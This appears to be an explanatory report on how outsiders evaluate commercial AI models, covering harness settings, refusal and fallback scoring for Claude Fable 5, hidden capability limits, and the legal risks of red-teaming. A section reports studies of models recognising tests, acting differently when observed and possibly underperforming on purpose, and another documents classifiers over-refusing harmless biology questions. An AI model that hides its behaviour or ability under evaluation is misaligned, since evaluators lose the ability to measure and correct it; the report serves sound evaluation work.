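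OpenAI had argued for these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it retained its reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra supports OpenAI's main point. Customers can use the same two settings.

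Which score better describes what a customer gets depends on the software they use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, use both settings, so the adapter is probably the closer match for people who use those products. API customers can get something similar by turning on the same settings. If their program keeps only the visible text, the Standard harness is the closer match. Neither score predicts how well Astra will do a customer's own work, which is unlikely to consist of small games with fixed rules.

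The 99.9% score is the better lower bound on what Astra can do, but the Standard harness is better for comparing developers because it gives every model the same interface. According to TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage made the same mistake. OpenAI gives only the 99.9% figure in the opening of its launch announcement.

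ARC Prize now plans to publish both results on its leaderboard with clear labels. It also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run code, and describes that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### When a model recognises the test

Models can detect signs that a request comes from a test, such as tidy wording, an artificial scenario or a question from a known benchmark. If they then behave differently, the test doesn't measure how they behave in ordinary use.

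*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models each answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. Each record's score was the share of "test" answers.

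The results are given as AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest.

These figures show that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they would notice one unprompted or would change their behaviour. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found that only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, a difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on the situation it infers it is in. It also cites Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who found that models did change their behaviour when they judged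 that someone was observing their outputs.

An evaluator is unsure of both the size and the direction of the error. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of test conversations, the rate in real use could be higher because the model was being careful during the test. It could also be lower, since Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake. A capable model could also hold back on a test of ability, which is one more reason to treat the score as a lower bound on its ability.

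Reading a model's reasoning helps only a little in telling whether it recognises a test. A remark such as "this looks like a test" is useful evidence, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Researchers with white-box access can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal values, which customers of a closed model can't see. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that these values differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it studied.

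She can write each question in two forms. One could read like an exam question, and the other like a hurried message from a parent whose child has just swallowed two kinds of tablet. If the error rates differ, she should report both and give more weight to the realistic version. If they match, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both as tests. She can also run the method of Li and colleagues on her own questions, since it needs only API access, and report how easily the model identifies them as tests.

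This problem weakens some claims more than others. A saved dangerous answer still refutes the claim that a model never gives one. A comparison between two models is weaker if one recognises tests more often than the other. The problem most weakens claims about how often a behaviour occurs in real use, because the evidence comes from test requests and not from real users' requests.

### What a report must record

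No binding standard tells independent evaluators what to publish. The International Network's guide, from July 2026, is the most useful current one for automated tests. It builds on a draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the agency invited comments until 31 March 2026. ISED's guide covers disclosure more broadly, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds questions about runs that the evaluator never published. For a test through purchased access, these guides and the problems above suggest recording:

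- the claim under test and the kind of use it concerns
- the exact model version, the provider and endpoint, the test dates, and the type of account
- the system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, length limits and tools, and whether any safeguards were off
- the harness, including what it carries over from one request to the next, and the exact version of the code
- where the questions came from, how many there are, which ones are related, and whether they are public
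- the number of answers per question, how the evaluator combined them, and how she treated errors and retries
- the scoring rule, the version and instructions of any grading model, and how often its scores matched a human's on a sample
- the result for every question, with an interval for the total and the method used to calculate it
- the prompts and settings she tried and rejected, and any complete runs she left out
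- any sign that the model recognised the test
- who paid, including free credits, and any other tie to a developer

The evaluator should keep the tested model's answers, along with the full requests to any grading model and its full replies, so that others can check the scoring.

An evaluator may have good reasons not to publish everything. ISED advises withholding dangerous material, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of future training data. Readers then have to trust that she didn't change the questions after seeing the answers. She can reduce this need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the question file before the test. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and almost any change to the file would produce a different one. If she later shows the questions to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash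 and confirm that they are the ones she started with.

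## Scoring refusals and answers from a substitute model

A test program is designed to score an answer to every question, but some products decline certain questions or pass them to a different model. The evaluator then has to decide how to score an empty reply and whether to count another model's answer.

### What Claude Fable 5 consists of

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's safety report, *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights. Anyone can buy Fable 5, but its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of the most advanced AI models, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners who defend critical software.

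When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the app notifies the user. In the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer them. So if two customers ask "Claude Fable 5" the same question, one can get an answer while the other gets nothing.

Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5, the model in our first example, also has such classifiers, although *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that its cybersecurity requests go to a fallback model less often than Fable 5's do.

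### What a refusal looks like in the data

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API answers a blocked request with an ordinary successful response rather than an error, and gives "refusal" as the reason the text stopped. If the block came before any output, the response contains no text. The response usually also names a category, such as cyber or biology, which identifies the classifier that blocked the request and is more than most APIs reveal. But the category can be empty, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that the model's own refusals can give the same stop reason.

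A program that checks only for errors will miss these refusals. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), a blog post by the AI company Caura.ai, describes a benchmark in which ten models grade one another's answers. In one run, Caura.ai's software logged all 110 of Fable 5's calls as successful, although at least four returned empty refusals to questions such as how a cell divides.

In the next run, Fable 5 returned blank answers to six of the 200 questions, and the other models graded these at around 1 out of 10. It averaged 8.35 and came third, 0.13 points behind the winner. If each blank scored exactly 1, its other answers averaged about 8.58, which would have put it first.

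Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, can record refusals separately, but an evaluator has to turn this on. According to the institute's *Fallbacks*, a refused task typically scores zero by default and looks the same as a real failure.

Answers from a fallback model are easier to spot, because the response names the model that wrote it. There are three complications:

- Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends its later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These turns lack the usual marker of a switch, so the evaluator has to check the model name and the usage record.
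- If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the refusal instead. A test that runs too fast can therefore contain fallback answers for some flagged questions and blanks for others.
- A classifier can stop Fable 5 partway through an answer. If the customer receives text as the model writes it, Opus 4.8 continues from what is already there. Otherwise it starts again, so the same question can produce a joint answer or one entirely by Opus 4.8.

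### Three scores from one test

Suppose an evaluator gives a product 1,000 tasks and its classifiers flag 80 of them. The main model gets 690 of the other 920 right, and the fallback model gets 48 of the 80 right. She can score this in three ways.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback model's answers | (690 + 48)/1,000 | 73.8% | How well does the product do for a customer who has turned fallback on? |
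| Count refusals as zero | 690/1,000 | 69.0% | How often does a customer without fallback get a right answer? |
| Leave flagged tasks out | 690/920 | 75.0% | How well does the main model do on the tasks it answers itself? |

None of these scores is what the main model would get without its classifiers. It might fail all 80 flagged tasks or solve all 80, so its score on the full set of 1,000 lies between 69.0% and 77.0%. This assumes that it would still solve 690 of the other 920, and it leaves out the usual margin of error. The range is always as wide as the share of flagged tasks, and better statistical methods can't narrow it. To narrow it, the evaluator would need access to the model with its safeguards switched off (see "What the API withholds and when more access is needed").

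The 75.0% figure is the easiest to misuse. Suppose a rival model without such classifiers gets 700 of the 920 unflagged tasks right and 40 of the 80 flagged ones. It did better on the 920 tasks, with 76.1%, but comparing its overall score of 74.0% with the 75.0% would make it look worse. An evaluator who excludes tasks for one model has to exclude them for every model she compares it with.

In a safety test, refusing a harmful request counts as a success, and refusing a harmless one counts as a false positive. The evaluator needs to send both kinds of request, since a product that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. With fallback on, she also has to judge the fallback model's answer, because that is what the user receives.

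### How evaluators scored Fable 5 at launch

Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the fallback answers. It tested Fable 5 before release in cooperation with Anthropic, rather than buying access anonymously. Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions.

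That fairly measures what a customer with fallback gets, but it makes the two models harder to compare. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place, and the two models should score about the same on those. A 7-point lead overall therefore implies a lead of about 7.7 points on the questions Fable 5 answered itself.

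Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused many questions, especially about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI also published scores that counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Fable 5's overall score barely fell, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th.

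Opus 4.8 thus supplied nearly 38 points of the higher GPQA score, and Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the questions. A reader who saw only the overall score would have concluded that the classifiers hardly mattered, which may be true for a law firm but not for a chemistry department.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks that a model carries out with software tools, separated the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those on which Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall.

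The Batch also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the pass rates, because an overall rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of the tasks involved Opus 4.8. The figures may come from different sets of tasks, or "refused" may have a broader meaning.

ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the data for 30 days. ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to keep none of it, so that its puzzles stay private. Anthropic says it doesn't train on the data it keeps, but ARC Prize would have had to take its word for that.

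The Batch concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This is right for biology, where outsiders received few answers from the model, but it seems too strong for subjects that the classifiers rarely flag.

In September, Vals AI published both kinds of score for the next version, using Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, a software benchmark. The score was 22.90% with that help allowed and 10.69% with all 195 tasks counted as failures.

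These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks. Fable 5.1 completed 67 tasks alone and solved 28 of them, or 42%. Without classifiers, it could have scored anywhere from 11% to 85%. This range is so wide that the benchmark gives almost no information about what the model itself can do, though it still measures what customers get.

### Tasks and sessions

Artificial Analysis's 8% is a share of benchmark tasks, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's statement that the classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A session is a customer's whole visit, which may include one request or hundreds. If each request had a 0.5% chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, 4.9% of ten-request sessions would contain at least one flagged request. For automated jobs with 100 requests, the figure would be 39%.

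Benchmarks also contain many science questions, while a typical customer may be writing software or editing a report. Both figures could therefore be correct, but neither measures how often Fable 5 will refuse to help a biology teacher with her lessons.

For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous researcher took 15 harmless multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and sent them through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

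| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on which subjects the researcher chose. The breakdown by subject is more useful. Even 15 questions are enough to show that the classifiers blocked most high-school biology questions. A fault in the test software is unlikely, because Opus 4.8 answered the same questions.

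The result for computer security is harder to interpret. The Batch reports Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. MMLU tests knowledge of concepts, while Vals AI's questions may have required the model to perform a task, such as analysing software. A refusal rate for "cybersecurity" therefore depends heavily on which questions the evaluator uses.

### The harness can change the refusal rate

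LatchBio, which runs biological research benchmarks, tested Fable 5.1 on its release day, 1 September 2026, and collected 10,552 task attempts. Fable 5.1 refused more often in a harness called Pi than in Claude Code on every benchmark that LatchBio tried in both. The largest gap was on SpatialBench-Verified, where it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity.

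LatchBio doesn't establish the cause. A harness adds its own instructions and controls what the model reads next, so the classifiers may receive quite different text for the same task. Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, and 40% of these refusals came from tasks in which it had opened a file in a common biological data format. The data might trigger the block even when the evaluator's original question looks harmless.

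Refusals also limited what LatchBio could conclude about the models' ability. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one drug-research benchmark, and LatchBio warned that those tasks might differ in difficulty from the ones Opus 5 answered. The report's examples suggest that Fable 5.1 reasons better about biology, but they can't show how much better.

### Retesting after the classifiers changed

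Anthropic can change a classifier without changing the model. When it restored Fable 5 after the suspension described in "Buying access without special treatment", it had added a cybersecurity classifier. Mercor then ran its benchmarks on Fable 5 a second time. Its report, *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, gives a score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June.

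| Test | June | After the re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE, Observability tasks (finding faults from a running system's records) | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents (professional work such as law and banking) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor blames the new classifier, which it says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8. The pattern supports this, because a weaker model would probably have done worse on all three kinds of task, whereas a filter would affect only tasks that resemble the requests it is meant to catch. Searching a system's records for faults might look like preparing an attack. Mercor could have strengthened its case by counting the tasks sent to Opus 4.8 in each run and showing that the losses were concentrated in those tasks.

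An evaluator who cites the June score for the later product, which has the same name, would therefore overstate the debugging performance customers get. Classifiers can change at any time, so she should record the share of flagged tasks, the fallback model and the test date with every score.

### The hidden limits on AI research

When the classifiers discussed so far act, the user sees a refusal or a change of model name. At launch, Fable 5 also had limits that gave no such sign. They applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

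Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the original passage from the system card. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make the answers less effective. It named three possible methods:

- changing the user's prompt before the model reads it
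- using steering vectors, which shift the values that the model computes internally and so push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small number of parameters to alter how the model responds

Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It disclosed the policy on launch day, but a customer who received a weakened answer would not have known it was weakened.

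Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting these requests and for hiding the restriction. It restricted them because it feared that Claude could speed up AI development in general, and in particular help other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical limits would also stop those most willing to break the terms.

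Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the criticism began, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because people can probe it to learn what triggers it. It said that a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target and cause very few false positives, which allowed it to release the model quickly.

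Critics objected mainly to the secrecy, although some opposed any such restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said the episode showed Anthropic was "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the same kind of research. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

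Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was more sympathetic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction, and that visible blocks would help people evade it, forcing the company to block more harmless requests. But he thought hiding the restriction was worse, because far more users would start to doubt the answers they got than the policy affected. He estimated that even ten times as many visible blocks would do less damage.

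He also argued that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, mostly through training. The objection is reasonable, but training changes the model for everyone, while a company can apply a hidden limit to only some requests. A broad visible filter is better for an evaluator than a narrow hidden one because she can count the blocked tasks and score them separately.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that its apps would visibly switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives. On 11 June it revised the system card to match.

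### Could outsiders have found the hidden limits?

The critics learned of the limits from the system card, not from testing the model. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. If Anthropic had left the passage out, outsiders would have had to detect the limits from the model's answers.

General testing would almost certainly have missed the limits. If they affected 0.03% of requests, an evaluator who sent 10,000 typical requests would expect about three weakened answers, and she would have no way to pick them out because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one. The MMD test in "Checking which model is answering" would not have helped either, because its signal at that share is less than a ten-millionth of its full strength.

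An evaluator who already suspected a limit on AI research could have done better by giving Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 several hundred tasks on training systems and several hundred on other kinds of programming. If Fable 5 led by ten points on the other tasks but trailed by five on training systems, the result would have been striking.

It still would not have proved that Anthropic was weakening the answers, since a model can be worse at one subject because of how its developer trained it. To rule this out, she would have needed the same model without the intervention, which no customer could buy. The limits might also have been too mild to reverse the order of the two models, and a lead that shrank from ten points to four would probably have looked like normal variation between subjects.

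In September, after Anthropic had made the limits visible, Vals AI ran a comparison of roughly this kind. It tested Fable 5.1 on five tasks in which a model does language-model research on its own. Fable 5.1 scored 35.03%, and Opus 5, the previous leader, scored 32.10%. These scores make a severe hidden limit on those tasks less likely, but they don't rule out a mild one.

Mowshowitz noted that many people online had confidently claimed that the true rate was well above 0.03%. Outsiders could not check either figure while the limits were hidden. Since the reversal, an evaluator can count the requests that the API refuses under the category for frontier AI development. Outsiders still can't measure the rate across all of Anthropic's traffic, or confirm from the answers alone that the company has removed every hidden limit.

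## Usage rules, account suspensions and legal risk

An evaluator who wants to measure how often a product refuses dangerous requests has to send some, and the provider's rules may forbid it. When she opens an account, she accepts terms of service that usually include a separate usage policy on what customers may ask the model to do. If she breaks either, the provider can close her account and, in principle, take legal action.

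### What the rules cover

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five providers in November 2025 and found that Anthropic's were the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's. The table shows how these two companies treat common kinds of testing.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" | Reportedly doesn't ban customers for using evaluation harnesses |
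| Red teaming and bypassing safeguards | Bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards | Bans bypassing "protective measures" in its consumer terms |
| Extracting data | Bans reverse engineering, copying a model through its answers, and getting round safeguards to obtain hidden reasoning | Bans reverse engineering or duplicating the service |
| Building competing models | Bans using answers to train them, with narrow exceptions | Bans it without the company's approval |
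| Exceptions | Case by case for approved partners, plus a safe harbor for research that follows its disclosure rules | A program with its own eligibility criteria, and tailored contracts for some governments |

OpenAI's entries come mostly from its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, and the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, which covers API customers. A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

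Anthropic has banned competing products since at least 2024, and its *K12 Terms* of July 2026 repeat the ban. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* adds that the policy effective 12 November 2026 requires customers to get Anthropic's authorization before training any other AI model on Claude's answers. The exceptions in the table come from Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

Google, DeepSeek and xAI have shorter and vaguer rules. All three have clauses on platform abuse, which providers often use to ban bypassing guardrails and evading account bans. Evaluators of Google's Gemini models also have to work out which rules apply to them, because Google has a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, terms for the Gemini API, and terms for all its APIs. Davidson and colleagues found these hard to navigate. Mistral, a French developer, forbids customers from reverse-engineering its service,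 according to ConductAtlas.

Some rules restrict what a study can be about, whatever its method. OpenAI doesn't let customers use its models to classify people by their personal traits, and Anthropic bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A psychologist who measures how well a model guesses personality from social media posts could therefore break OpenAI's rules without trying to bypass any safeguard.

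### Which tests are allowed

This table applies OpenAI's rules, which are the most specific about testing, to tests described in earlier sections.

| Test | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematics or programming benchmark | Allowed | OpenAI expressly permits benchmarking |
| Ordinary questions about medicines, to see whether the answers are safe | Unclear | This is model evaluation, which OpenAI permits, but arguably also safety testing |
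| A statistical test of which model is answering | Unclear | OpenAI's definition of reverse engineering includes trying to discover the service's "underlying components" |
| Publishing saved answers | Unclear | Someone else may train a competing model on them |
| Dangerous requests, to count refusals | Forbidden without permission | This is the most natural meaning of "unsolicited safety testing" |
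| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) | Forbidden without permission | OpenAI bans circumventing safeguards |
| Training a rival model on the answers | Forbidden | OpenAI bans it even if someone else does the training |

The phrase "unsolicited safety testing" was already in OpenAI's policy in October 2025, but OpenAI doesn't define it. Taken literally, it covers our evaluator's questions about medicines, though OpenAI probably didn't have people like her in mind. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API and wants outsiders to be able to find safety and bias problems. That policy is old, with sample wording about GPT-3, but OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page still lists it. The policy also lets OpenAI take "appropriate actions" over publications on security or misuse, without specifying them.

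The Services Agreement also bars each side from making public statements about its relationship with the other without written permission. This would cover an evaluator's disclosure that OpenAI gave her free credits, which "Buying access without special treatment" recommends. If the agreement and the publication policy conflict, the agreement prevails. Evaluators regularly publish results about OpenAI's models, so the company evidently tolerates much of this, but a written exception would protect them better.

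The rules on training also affect evaluators who have no plans to build a model. OpenAI allows benchmarking, so a testing company can use GPT-6 Astra to grade other models' answers and publish the scores. But if the company also sells the grades to a developer that competes with OpenAI, and the developer uses them to choose training data for its next model, both have used OpenAI's model to provide training feedback, which OpenAI bans. The ban applies to people who supply such material for others, and to answers they first collected for an evaluation.

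The paired accounts described in "Buying access without special treatment" seem compatible with OpenAI's Services Agreement if the evaluator follows its account rules. The agreement requires accurate account information and forbids customers from sharing a login between users or configuring the service to avoid usage limits. So a colleague can open the second account in her own name and run the tests herself, but the evaluators shouldn't use it to get a higher rate limit.

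### Asking for permission

OpenAI can grant a partner an exception to its usage policy, sometimes with written terms. It considers who the partner is, what they propose and which safeguards they will use. An evaluator with an exception can run tests with little fear of suspension, but an approved account is a poor way to test the safeguards ordinary customers get.

A researcher may not need individual permission. On its page for reporting security flaws, OpenAI promises a safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows its rules, which take precedence over its other agreements. Researchers must use their own accounts, report problems promptly, and keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI's security team authorizes publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. A jailbreak study that follows these rules may therefore be allowed even though the usage policy forbids it. The section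 "The 2024 safe harbor proposal and what followed" covers how much protection such promises give.

OpenAI doesn't normally pay for jailbreaks. When OpenAI (2026) launched a separate reward program for safety problems in March, it excluded them, apart from occasional private campaigns that researchers can apply to join. But it invites reports of models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning. A researcher who comes across such a leak can report it for a reward, but bypassing a safeguard to produce one may break the usage policy.

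### How enforcement works

OpenAI monitors use with both automated and manual methods. Anthropic has a team that designs detection systems. The company can warn a customer, suspend the account or close it. Both companies accept appeals.

Automated detection is a particular problem for safety tests because a good set of harmful questions consists of the requests the system is meant to catch. Even if the evaluator has a careful research plan, the requests don't show it.

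Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI makes reasonable efforts to notify customers before suspending them, but can act without notice where necessary. It also commits to helping restore access promptly once it verifies that the customer has fixed the problem. OpenAI must give a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before ending the contract over it. Anthropic can suspend API access without liability if it finds a security or compliance issue, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

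Anthropic publishes figures on how often it bans accounts. The older figures come from the January version of its page (Anthropic, 2026) and the newer ones from the July update (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
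| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3% | 11% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the second period, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. The higher success rate could mean that its systems became less accurate or that it became more willing to reverse bans. In the first half of 2026 it reversed about 230 bans a day, so evaluators should plan for the risk of a mistaken ban.

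The 11% applies only to bans that were appealed, and very few people appealed. If those bans were typical of all bans, about 1.2 million bans were mistaken. If everyone with a good case appealed, the number was 42,000. The true number is probably in between, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

These figures don't show how many researchers were affected. Anthropic doesn't separate researchers from spammers, fraudsters or customers in unsupported countries, and may not know which banned users were doing research. The figures also don't include how long appeals take. A week's delay would be a nuisance for a one-off benchmark but could ruin a drift study that depends on hourly measurements.

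### Researchers who lost access

The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, an artist who tested the image generator Midjourney. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in 2024 that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, justification or refund, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

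Midjourney had a reason to dislike this research, since evidence that a model reproduces protected images could help a copyright holder sue. It also added a warning to its terms that if a user's infringement costs it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is partly his account of the dispute.

Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether those researchers broke a rule or how the companies responded. They described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

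Daily News' *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses*, a more recent but undated item on a news aggregator, reports that a user complained on social media about a ban linked to an evaluation harness. An Anthropic representative replied that the company doesn't ban people for using harnesses with other models, and blamed a false positive by an automated account classifier. The item names neither the user nor the representative, so it is weak evidence. If the account is right, even a test that the rules allow can lead to a ban.

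The risk of suspension also deters some research. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who delay or narrow their work because they need the same account for other projects. Some choose milder attacks, or test text when images might reveal a more serious problem. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who went ahead with safety research, so it can't show how many others gave up. Because some research is deterred, a shortage of published jailbreaks for a model is poor evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak.

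An evaluator can reduce the damage from a suspension by running her ordinary measurements before any risky tests and keeping copies of all her data outside the provider's service. For the riskiest tests, she could use a model with public weights, which she can run without an account that could be suspended. This is one reason so much red-teaming research has used Meta's Llama models. Results from such a model would apply to that model, and might be weak evidence about the safeguards around a commercial product.

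### Why providers restrict testing

Providers restrict safety testing partly because they can't easily tell it from misuse. Someone who sends 300 requests for help making a nerve agent may be measuring how often the model refuses, or may be trying to get instructions. If a provider exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers could make the same claim, and the safeguards would do little to stop them.

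Longpre and colleagues accept that good-faith research is hard to distinguish from misuse, but they point out that people with bad intentions will probe a model whatever the rules are. A ban on probing therefore mostly deters people who would have reported what they found. A researcher's intentions are hard to verify during a test, but after a suspension she can show her test plan, affiliation and earlier publications. The difficulty of sorting requests automatically is therefore a better argument for the first suspension than for rejecting an appeal.

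OpenAI gives a separate reason for restricting the use of its answers in training, which is that a model trained on them could acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is a reasonable concern, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive matters.

### Legal exposure in the United States

Breach of contract is the most direct legal risk. An evaluator who sends a forbidden prompt has broken her agreement with OpenAI, but OpenAI would still have to show that the breach caused it a loss. The May 2025 agreement normally limits what either side can owe the other to the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. That limit would be $5,100 for an evaluator who had paid only for the GPT-6 Astra test described earlier.

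The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a company might argue that a deliberate jailbreak is wilful misconduct. It also doesn't cover her duty to compensate OpenAI for certain claims by other people. Most disputes go to private arbitration, although OpenAI can ask a court to order someone to stop abusing the service.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, carries heavier penalties. It covers people who access a computer without authorization or who exceed their authorized access, and it allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second category. A police officer had been paid to search a licence-plate database, which his department's rules forbade. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the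 database. People exceed their access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

This helps a paying customer who sends a forbidden question through her own account, because she is allowed to use the service and has only broken a rule about how to use it. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because a company could argue that its safeguards put some answers off limits and that the prompt bypassed them. The Court also left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. An evaluator who opens a new account after a ban is probably in a weaker position, because the provider has withdrawn its permission.

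When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, as Longpre and colleagues note. This was a defence argument, not a CFAA claim against the newspaper, but it is still likely to worry researchers who have no legal department.

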